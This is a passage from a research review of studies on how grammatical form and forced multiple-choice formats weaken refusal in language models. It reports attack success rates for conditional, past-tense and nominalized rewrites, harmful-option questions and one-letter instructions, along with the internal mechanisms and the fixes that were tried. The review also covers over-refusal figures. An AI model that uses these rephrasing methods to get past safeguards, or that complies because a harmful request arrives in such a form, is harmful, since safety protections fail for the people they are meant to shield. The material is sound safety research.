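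The results for the future tense seem to conflict with those from 2024, when questions about the future succeeded more often than direct requests. Those questions had 20 attempts in the 2024 experiment. They were also compared mainly with commands, while Said and Sani used "how to" phrases as their direct requests. The higher success rate in 2024 may therefore have come partly from turning commands into questions.

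### Eight forms of the same request

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues separated these changes in *Mood Matters*. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, all originally commands. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each command in seven other forms:

- a statement
- a conditional, which puts the request hypothetically
- a nominalized form, which turns the action into a noun, as "the repair of a bicycle" does for "repair a bicycle"
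- active questions in the present, past and future tenses
- a passive question in the present tense

The team tested 16 open models from eight families, with up to 70 billion parameters. A harmful request counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts got a harmful answer. WildGuard, an open moderation model, classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 91.7% of a sample of 120. In nine of the ten mismatches, it classified compliance as refusal, so the reported success rates may be slightly low.

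The conditional was the most successful form on every model. Compared with commands, it raised the success rate by 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the rise was greater for the larger model.

Commands and conditionals each got ten attempts, but repeated attempts can still widen the gap between their success rates. If one form works 1% of the time and another 8%, the gap is 7 percentage points after one attempt and about 47 after ten independent attempts. On Gemma-2 2B, the gap between commands and conditionals was 24 points with one deterministic answer per request and 60 points with ten attempts.

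The next table shows Gemma-2 2B's single answers to the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Form | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |
| Nominalized | 21 | 13 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |

Turning a command into a present-tense question produced 11 harmful answers, and putting the question in the past tense produced 6 more. The original past-tense attack made both changes at once, so tense probably caused only part of its effect.

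Commands and statements got the fewest harmful answers, but also the most refusals of harmless requests. Gemma-2 2B wrongly refused 25 harmless commands and only 8 harmless conditionals. It also often refused harmful statements, so a request doesn't have to be a command to trigger refusal. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements may express harmful intent more explicitly than the other forms.

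The researchers checked samples of the rewrites for grammar but do not report checking whether they kept the original meaning. In the five-form experiment, 18% of indirect questions failed a check of that kind. If a similar share of these rewrites lost their meaning, that could explain much of the smallest rise but not the largest. The conditional's strong effect also supports the suspicion that hypothetical wording, and not just emotion, helped the fearful and curious requests succeed in Panda and Rai's test.

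### Choosing the worst form afterwards

The headline figures use whichever form had the highest success rate on each model. A maximum picked from observed results tends to be too high because it partly reflects luck, a bias known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) explains that the bias is greatest when there are many close competitors.

Taking the highest of the seven success rates would overstate the true rate by roughly 7 points on average if all seven rewritten forms were equally effective and their errors were independent. This estimate uses a standard error of 5 points, the maximum for 100 requests. A bias of that size would be smaller than the smallest reported rise, which is 15 points.

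Klerings and colleagues also used a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They drew 10,000 samples of the requests, allowing repeats and keeping all forms of a request together. In each sample, they chose the worst form again and calculated how far its success rate exceeded that of commands. The spread of these differences gave a 95% interval, and they report that the rise was robust on all 16 models.

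Choosing the worst form again in every sample lets the interval reflect uncertainty about which form is worst, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because the result in each sample is also a maximum. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to correct this bias. When the options are nearly equal, using separate data to choose the winner and to measure it reduces bias most, while subtracting a bootstrap estimate of the bias gives the lowest mean squared error. *Mood Matters* reports the interval without correcting for the bias.

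The bias is probably small in this case because the same form came out worst on all 16 models, which would rarely happen by luck alone. But every model received the same rewrites, so any quirk in the conditional versions would affect all the results. The bootstrap resampled the requests but not their wording, so it can't show whether another writer's conditionals would work as well.

### Can the models still recognise harm?

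A model might answer a harmful conditional because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and still doesn't refuse. To distinguish these, Klerings and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They averaged the activations for harmful commands and for harmless commands, then checked which average a new request resembled more. At each layer, the score was

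cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where h is the request's average activation, the two μ terms are the group averages, and cos measures how closely two directions match. They averaged the scores across layers, and a score of zero or more counted as harmful.

The team trained the probe on 70% of the commands and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight forms. The probe's accuracy was about 70% in every form, but the attack success rate varied greatly. The team concludes that the models' internal representation of harm is stable and that refusal fails at a later stage.

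The probe is weak evidence for that conclusion. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the harmless requests were designed to resemble the harmful ones, which made the task harder. The probe could also be relying on topic words, which change little when the grammar changes.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of problem in other harm probes. The probes were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data, but often missed most harmful requests from new collections. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still labelled most of these requests harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. The probe in *Mood Matters* worked on new sentence forms, so it did not rely only on the grammar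 of commands, but it may have relied on vocabulary.

Steering, which changes a model's activations directly, gives better evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that strengthening a harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. These results support the separation reported in *HARC*, but they do not show that it explains how conditionals affect refusals.

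### A feature for commands

Klerings and colleagues next looked for a signal in Gemma-2 2B that connects grammar to refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature has an automatically written label describing the text that activates it.

The search adapted a method from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), by Lee, Breck and Arditi, and had three steps:

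1. The team took harmful conditionals that Gemma had answered and measured the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15. They calculated how much a small increase in each feature in layers 1 to 5 would raise that value.
2. They kept features that were more active for commands than for conditionals in separate collections of ordinary text.
3. From the 50 highest-ranked features in each layer, they chose those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them.

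The strongest feature was in layer 5, and its label describes imperative verbs and expressions related to commands. Gemma had complied with harmful requests in 97 cases across the seven other forms. Strengthening this feature made Gemma refuse all 97. Three randomly chosen features, strengthened by the same amount, turned an average of 18% of these cases into refusals.

Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands. With the feature weakened, it stopped refusing in 23 cases but gave harmful help in only 8. In one of the harmless replies, when asked to argue for killing everyone over fifty, it described what the world would lose without them.

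### What the asymmetry implies

These results suggest that grammar and harmful content both contribute to refusal. One simple explanation is that the model refuses when their combined effect passes a threshold. A harmful command is usually far enough above the threshold that weakening the command signal makes little difference. A harmful conditional that the model answers may be just below it, so strengthening the signal makes the model refuse.

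Strengthening the feature also made Gemma refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests on sensitive topics that it had previously answered, depending on the grammatical form. In a separate test with 60 everyday commands and no steering, three larger models refused at most 1%, so a command on an innocent subject is not enough to cause refusal.

The grammar of a command makes refusal more likely, but refusal doesn't require it. In experiments by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma refused 98 of 100 harmful statements and 76 of 100 harmful conditionals without any steering. It also refused most harmful commands after the researchers weakened the command feature. These results contradict the "necessary" part of their suggestion that grammatical form is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal".

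The design also exaggerates the asymmetry. The researchers tested strengthening only on requests that Gemma had already answered, many of which were probably close to the threshold. They tested weakening on all the harmful commands, including those that Gemma would refuse firmly. They also chose the amount of strengthening that raised the refusal signal most, but the smallest amount of weakening needed to bring it below the average for answered requests.

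The random features are a weak control because the search selected the command feature for how much it raises the refusal signal, while the random features were not selected for this effect. A better control would use features that affect refusal just as strongly but have no connection to grammar.

The feature's label may also be too narrow. Two features labelled as responding to "how to" phrases, which are not necessarily commands, turned 91% and 96% of the harmful answers into refusals. Refusal may depend on whether the user wants instructions, whatever the grammar. Similar features in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals. Weakening them made the models comply in 23% and 3% of cases.

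### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues trace the effect to post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. They examined the last sentence of each English prompt in this data for three open model families and counted commands and questions. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the prompts at each stage for Olmo-3, 59% to 81% for Apertus, and 60% to 82% for Tulu-3. Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

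If most refusal examples are commands, a model could learn to refuse requests partly because they are phrased as commands. This is a case of mismatched generalization. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in models that accept images. Changing only the first question word could stop a model from refusing, which they traced to question words that were common in the safe or unsafe fine-tuning examples.

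Test collections can hide the weakness because they often have the same bias. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that every harmful request in AdvBench is a command. The original JailbreakBench requests are commands too.

However, the share of commands doesn't explain the differences between models. Apertus had the lowest share in its first stage of post-training, yet Apertus 8B showed the largest rise. In the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 data, commands and questions were more evenly balanced in the safety examples than in the rest, but both families were still vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to the many commands elsewhere in the data. Three families are too few to settle the question by counting, so the team also ran a training experiment.

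### Retraining with varied grammar

They trained three models from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a tenth of the Tulu-3 instruction data. One model received no safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, written entirely as commands for one model and in a mixture of forms for the other. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

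| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalized | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety training on commands alone worked perfectly for harmful requests phrased as commands, but hardly at all for those phrased as conditionals. Training on a mix of grammatical forms cut the success rate of conditional requests from 85% to 8%. Scores on four general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following changed little. This is strong evidence that varied safety examples can fix much of the problem.

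Klerings and colleagues say the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but 8% is the new rate for conditionals only. After mixed training, plain commands had the highest rate, at 23%, up from zero. The mixed set contained fewer harmful commands, while most of the ordinary training data still taught the model to obey commands. The researchers think the increase might shrink with more training data.

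Even without safety examples (first column), the success rate was 52 points higher for conditionals than for commands. Training on harmful commands widened the gap to 85 points, so this training explains only part of the difference. Some of it may come from pretraining or the rest of the instruction data, or conditionals may be easier to answer in a way that the judge rates as harmful.

### The cost in over-refusal

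*Mood Matters* does not report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests (over-refusal). Earlier attempts to fix the past-tense weakness suggest that over-refusal can be high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests mixed with ordinary conversations, then tested it on requests it had not seen. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 24% and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal reached 22%. At 30%, over-refusal reached 61%.

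In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried a more targeted repair on four open models. They looked for attention heads that were involved when past-tense requests succeeded but not when they failed. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Switching these heads off lowered the success rate by only 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. They therefore trained a rescaling of the heads' output to encourage refusal, fine-tuned the model with the rescaling in place, and then removed the rescaling.

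The targeted method caused less over-refusal than heavy fine-tuning on refusals, but did not avoid it. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on data with 30% refusals cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 51% to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 12.9%. With the targeted method, past-tense attacks succeeded 8% of the time and the model refused 70.5% of those harmless requests.

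## Multiple-choice questions in which every option is harmful

A model answering in its own words can decline a request however it is phrased, but a multiple-choice question can take away that freedom. In a forced choice, the model is told to pick from a list of options that doesn't include declining. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that many models that refused harmful open-ended questions would pick a harmful option from a list and explain the choice. The effect was very large on some models and tiny on others.

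### Seven formats

Chen and colleagues wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories: public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, theft and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Each question had four harmful options that were plausible answers to it. The team then translated the set into English and had native speakers proofread it. Every question appeared in seven formats:

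1. the question alone
2. the question and its options, with no instruction to choose
3. the same, labelled as a multiple-choice question
4. an added instruction to choose one option
5. an added request to explain the choice
6. an added request for the concrete procedure
7. an added request for a better method, if the model knows one

The researchers tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including one both with and without reasoning, for 15 sets of results. Each model answered each question once per format, so extra attempts cannot explain any rise in the success rate. GPT-4o judged every response under three differently worded sets of instructions, and three of the researchers settled disagreements. A response counted as a success if it gave harmful help, or if it chose, ranked or justified a harmful option and wrote more than the option's letter. The verdicts matched human labels on 96% of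 a sample of 300.

The table shows attack success rates in percent on the Chinese questions, with averages for both languages at the bottom.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.7 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 65.7 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
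| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 56.0 | 72.3 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 7.0 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 49.0 | 74.0 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Average, Chinese | 5.0 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| Average, English | 6.0 | 12.5 | 31.4 | 42.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 46.8 |

GPT-5 never complied with more than 5 of the 300 Chinese questions. GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 1.0% to 31.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from zero to 72.3%. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2's compliance rate reached 96.7%.

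The formats differ in how much they require and how tightly they constrain the answer, so the table alone cannot show which difference matters. In two further tests on GPT-4o, dropping the request for an explanation from format 5 barely changed the success rate (31.0% to 30.0%), but keeping that request and removing the options cut the rate to 8.7%. Format 2, which lists the options without an instruction to choose, had a success rate of only 1.3%. On this model, the effect seems to need both the harmful options and the instruction to choose one.

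Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently, with the success rate rising from 16.0% to 78.0% when the question also asked for an explanation. Some of that increase may come from the scoring. Format 4 asks only for a letter, which does not count as a success, so a model could pick a harmful option in both formats and count as safe in format 4. The instruction to choose also asks which option is most likely, not which would work best, so a model could read it as a question about what offenders usually do.

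### Why asking for more can bring refusal back

The average success rate on the Chinese questions was 21 percentage points lower for format 6 than for format 5, even though format 6 asks for more harmful detail. Qwen3-Max dropped from 65.7% to 20.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 78.0% to 6.0%.

Chen and colleagues describe forced choice as a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm, similar to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. A multiple-choice question leads the model to compare options rather than consider whether to answer at all. A request for the concrete procedure may make the harm obvious again. It also more closely resembles the requests that developers use to train refusal, which probably include many for instructions and few for explanations of exam answers. Jordan's rewriting test fits this account, since models that had sometimes refused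 to produce something usable nearly always agreed to explain the same topic. But Chen and colleagues did not test why refusal returned.

This explanation does not account for some exceptions to the pattern. In English, the average fell by only 5 points between formats 5 and 6, and Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 49.7% of the questions in format 6. If asking for a procedure simply exposed the harm, the average should have fallen about as much in both languages. On the Chinese questions, GPT-5 mini's rate rose from 6.3% to 19.0%.

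### Questions written by other models

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 harmful multiple-choice questions in Chinese. The recovery nearly disappeared on these questions. The table shows average success rates in percent, calculated from each model's results.

| Questions written by | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.2 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 32.6 |
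| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9 | 51.3 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 21.2 | 78.4 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

Even GPT-5 complied with 82.7% of its own questions in format 5. Claude Sonnet 4 is unrelated to the three models that wrote questions, yet its compliance rose from 5.7% on the human-written questions to 99.7% on GPT-5's. A weakness for text from the same model family therefore can't fully explain the increase.

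The researchers suggest that stronger models write questions closer to the boundary of what a model should refuse, and that wording and directness may also contribute. The results for the first two formats support the idea that these questions were milder or more ambiguous. Models answered them about three to four times as often as the human-written ones, even when the questions appeared alone. Adding GPT-5's options raised the average to 89.5% without any instruction to choose, so pressure to choose cannot be the main cause. If a model treats a question as acceptable, it may treat a request for the procedure the same way and not go back to refusing.

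These near-perfect success rates are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they look. Chen and colleagues say that people checked the human-written questions, but they describe no such check for the model-written ones. They also did not apply their stricter measure of harm to the answers.

### What the asker gains

The stricter measure counts only responses that contain concrete steps or other information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. It is meant to exclude responses that only choose among the four options, which arguably give the asker very little because the asker supplied the options. On this measure, the average rate for the Chinese questions was 4.7% in format 1 and 53.4% in format 5. The rates for the English questions were similar, at 5.0% and 51.7%. More than nine in ten of the successes in format 5 met the stricter standard.

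In practice the standard was looser than this definition, because the judge was also instructed to accept a logical reason in favour of the harmful option, which is what format 5 is designed to elicit. In one published example, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared four places to hide and explained why three were riskier. That could help someone decide, but it is not a procedure. Still, two people labelled a sample of 300 responses by the written definition, with a third settling their disagreements, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 92.7% of the time, so the looser instructions probably don't account for most of the rise.

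GPT-4o's choices were also not arbitrary. When the researchers shuffled the options, it picked the same one again in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers do not report whether its choices were good advice.

The objection is still partly right, because the harmful content depends largely on the options. Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful options with harmless ones and left the harmful questions unchanged. On four models, the stricter success rate in format 5 fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0%, so the models rarely added harmful content of their own. A model can therefore compare and explain several ideas that someone already has, but it may offer little to someone who has none. However, another model can supply the ideas, as the three models that wrote the extra questions did.

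Chen and colleagues also compared format 5 with two older jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, making one attempt per English question. Format 5 succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% for DAN, a role-play prompt, and 25.7% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters. The judge for the two older attacks required detailed harmful help, so it is fairer to compare their results with format 5's 64.0% on the stricter measure.

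### Adding a way to refuse

The simplest remedy is to list refusal as a fifth option. The next table shows success rates in percent for the English questions in format 5.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |

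The large drops suggest that most of these models could identify the questions as unacceptable and needed only an easy way to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option for just 2.0% of the questions, refused in its own words for another 33.3%, and complied with the rest.

A safety preamble, a system message telling the model to put safety and ethics first, also cut GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues tested the preamble only on GPT-4o, and they do not report whether either remedy made models refuse harmless questions more often.

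A refusal option helps only where the developer writes the questions, as in an exam tutor or a content-moderation tool, because a malicious user would leave it out. System messages and further training don't have that weakness. Chen and colleagues tried further training on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well. When they mixed 210 harmful questions with 210 harmless ones in the same format, the attack's success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. The test was small, but the harmless examples evidently taught the model to respond to the content and not just the format.

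An earlier benchmark, *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), shows that models do not always choose a refusal when it is listed as an option. It paired each of 1,442 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal, and instructed models to choose the better answer with harmlessness as the priority. GPT-4 Turbo gave no harmful answers to the plain requests but failed 6.5% of the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, failures rose from zero to 20.5%, and for Llama-3-8B from 2.1% to 66.1%, which is worse than choosing at random.

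These failures differ from jailbreaks because a model that picks the harmful answer shows bad judgement but tells the user nothing that was not already in the question. Declining to choose also counted as a failure, accounting for 13.9 percentage points of Llama 2 13B's 31.6% failure rate. *SG-Bench* therefore mainly shows that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still be poor at recognising a good refusal.

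### When a model must answer

Ordering a model to answer also suppresses mistaken refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to do harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is from the viewpoint of a given kind of person. Some prompts let the model answer freely, some asked for only the label, and some also required it to pick one. Models tended to refuse more when they could answer freely.

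On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the free-answer prompts but 13.2% of all prompts. If the three kinds of prompt were equally common, nearly all of its refusals came from the free-answer prompts. By the same calculation, the two Llama 2 models seem to have refused more often when told to give only a label. The effect is thus common but not universal, and it can be useful when the model would otherwise have refused by mistake.

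*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested what models do when no listed answer is right. Later papers describe the result in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues write that the models tended to refuse, but Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) write in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that aligned models tended to pick an invalid option instead of abstaining. The 2026 paper traces the effect of forced choice to an early commitment to an answer letter.

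Both descriptions are accurate but refer to different experiments in the same paper. The main tests used questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine, with only wrong options. GPT-4o answered every arithmetic question correctly when the right answer was listed. When the right answer was missing and the prompt gave no warning, GPT-4o never pointed this out. Alignment training often made models less likely to reject the wrong options. The pretrained version of Qwen2-Math-7B rejected them 99% of the time and the aligned version 16%, although the aligned version of DeepSeekMath-7B rejected them every time. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers the possible explanation that models choose the least wrong option without treating it as correct.

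The smaller experiment had 50 questions with unsafe or plainly wrong options, and the models mostly refused to answer them. The table shows the refusal rates in percent.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned that the answer may be missing | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| No warning | 88 | 80 | 96 |
| Told to choose exactly one option | 68 | 60 | 82 |

Models usually refused in every condition, but less often as the instruction became stricter. This matches the direction of the results in *When Choices Become Risks*, but the questions themselves were harmless. One asked how to dispose of used motor oil safely, and both options would have polluted the environment. A model that chose either option gave bad advice to someone with a good purpose, which is a different failure from helping someone with a harmful purpose.

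That difference may also explain why reasoning helped much more in one study than in the other. Góral and colleagues found that models rejected wrong answers much more often when asked to reason step by step. In Chen and colleagues' format 5, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.7% of the Chinese questions with reasoning and 96.0% without it, and reasoning made no real difference in English. The harmful options were plausible answers to the question, so they contained no factual error that reasoning could reveal.

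### Format and safety scores

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score, but the format can change the score even when no one asks for harmful help. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five leading models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as safe or correct.

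| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Models scored lower on the three safety tests in multiple-choice form than in open-ended form, but higher on general knowledge. A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps do not prove that the models behaved less safely. Gringras treats them as differences in measurement. The format can still change which model looks safest. On resisting the user's opinion, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

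## Why an instruction to answer with one letter suppresses refusal

A model told to answer with a single letter cannot refuse without breaking the instruction. Epifantsev and colleagues examined how this affects refusal inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They found that the instruction to output only a letter affected refusal much more than the list of options did. The evidence for how the instruction works inside the model is weaker, and most of it comes from Llama.

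### The WMDP questions

The researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, unlike the questions from Chen and colleagues, in which every option was harmful.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) after working out how a model might help an attacker. Because a public test containing real weapons instructions would itself be dangerous, the questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, or a component of it, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They wanted to measure hazardous knowledge and test methods for making a model forget it.

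Epifantsev and colleagues made the questions open-ended by removing the options. They also reworded 830 questions that referred to the options, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

### Refusal in the two formats

For the multiple-choice version, the researchers used a system message to instruct the model to output only the letter of the correct answer. They counted a refusal whenever the most probable next token was not A, B, C or D. For the open-ended version, they sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched them for phrases such as "I cannot".

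The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even when they usually refused the open-ended versions. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same whether it refused the open-ended version often, sometimes or never, so it could evidently choose the right answer to many questions that it refused in open-ended form.

Refusals were also uncommon when the questions were open-ended. The published counts imply refusal rates of 10.1% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen, so the format changed the outcome for only a small minority of questions. These low rates are not necessarily a failure, because the questions leave out the most dangerous material and many have legitimate uses.

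The phrase search may have miscounted some replies as refusals, since a reply might contain "I can't" only because the question is unclear without its options. Gringras found that counting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings in the scaffolding study.

Older models showed a similar effect on much milder questions. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models survey questions about public issues, with instructions that ranged from choosing an option to replying with a single letter. Stricter instructions generally produced fewer refusals, and five of the six models refused most often under the loosest instruction.

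The same study shows that reading only the first token can misidentify a model's answer. For Llama 2 7B, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the model's written answer in more than 60% of cases. Epifantsev and colleagues reduced this risk by considering every possible token instead of only the listed answers. But they did not let the model continue past the first token, so they would have counted a letter followed by a refusal as an answer.

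### Reading the model layer by layer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers and chooses the next token after the last one. The researchers used a method called the tuned lens to estimate which token the model was heading towards at each layer. It computes

p = softmax(W · norm(A h + b)),

where h is the activation at that layer. A and b are a trained correction that converts h into the form used by the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

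The researchers looked for signs of refusal by tracking the probability of its usual first token, which is "I" for Llama and "I" or "As" for Qwen. The table shows the layers in which each probability rose.

| Model | Total layers | Correct letter, multiple choice | Refusal token, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15–18 | 11–25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 22–25 | 16–35 |

On multiple-choice questions, the correct letter's probability jumped within a few layers, and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version. On open-ended questions, the refusal token's probability rose gradually, and it rose further on questions the model usually refused.

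Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast process for producing a letter suppresses a slower one that leads to refusal. The timing only partly fits this, because the letter rose more steeply but the refusal token began to rise several layers earlier in both models. The two measurements also come from different prompts, so they cannot show that one process stops the other.

There is better evidence that a few middle layers determine which letter the model chooses. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) took harmless questions and moved the correct answer to a different position in the list. They then copied activations from one version into the other to see which layers changed the model's answer. In models including Llama 3.1 8B, one to three middle layers were responsible for the change. A small number of attention heads in later layers then made the chosen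 letter more probable.

### Similarity to the refusal direction

The next test used the refusal direction. Epifantsev and colleagues calculated it much as Arditi and colleagues had, but from a separate collection of prompts, BeaverTails, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction r and the activation h for each WMDP question:

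cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|).

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table shows results at layer 11 of Llama. The WMDP rows cover questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts.

| Prompts | Similarity to refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
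| WMDP, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

The open-ended questions were about a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones. The same questions in multiple-choice form were barely distinguishable from harmless prompts. The activations were at an angle of about 88 degrees to the refusal direction for multiple-choice questions and 83 degrees for open-ended ones. The paper's abstract describes the multiple-choice activations as roughly three times further from the refusal direction, but that figure is a ratio of cosines, not of distances.

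Removing the refusal direction made the refusal token less likely in open-ended questions but barely changed the choice of letter. This supports the view that the direction affects refusal, not knowledge of the answer.

The multiple-choice version differed from the open-ended one in length and system message as well as in its options, and any of these differences could have lowered the similarity. The measure also assumes that a single direction represents refusal well. Joad and colleagues found several different directions, and those for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for unclear questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. If some of the open-ended WMDP refusals were complaints about unclear questions, a direction based on harmful prompts would represent them poorly.

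In Qwen, the order was the same, but all the WMDP similarities were close to zero. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because they had only 67 refused questions to compare.

### Disabling the heads that promote the letter

The layer readings and the similarities are correlations. To look for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled attention heads that raise the scores of the answer letters. They gave each head the score

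g = average over questions of Σ W[y] · norm(o),

where o is the head's output, W[y] converts it into a score for the letter y, and the sum covers A, B, C and D. They ranked the heads on one set of correctly answered questions and tested the effect of disabling them on another.

Disabling the top ten heads in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 on questions that the model mostly refused when they were open-ended, and raised the probability of the refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

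Disabling the heads only slightly restored refusal. The correct letter was still about 13 times as probable as the refusal token, so the model would normally still have answered. A letter-free prompt format, described below, gave the refusal token a probability of about 0.5, ten times as high as disabling the heads did.

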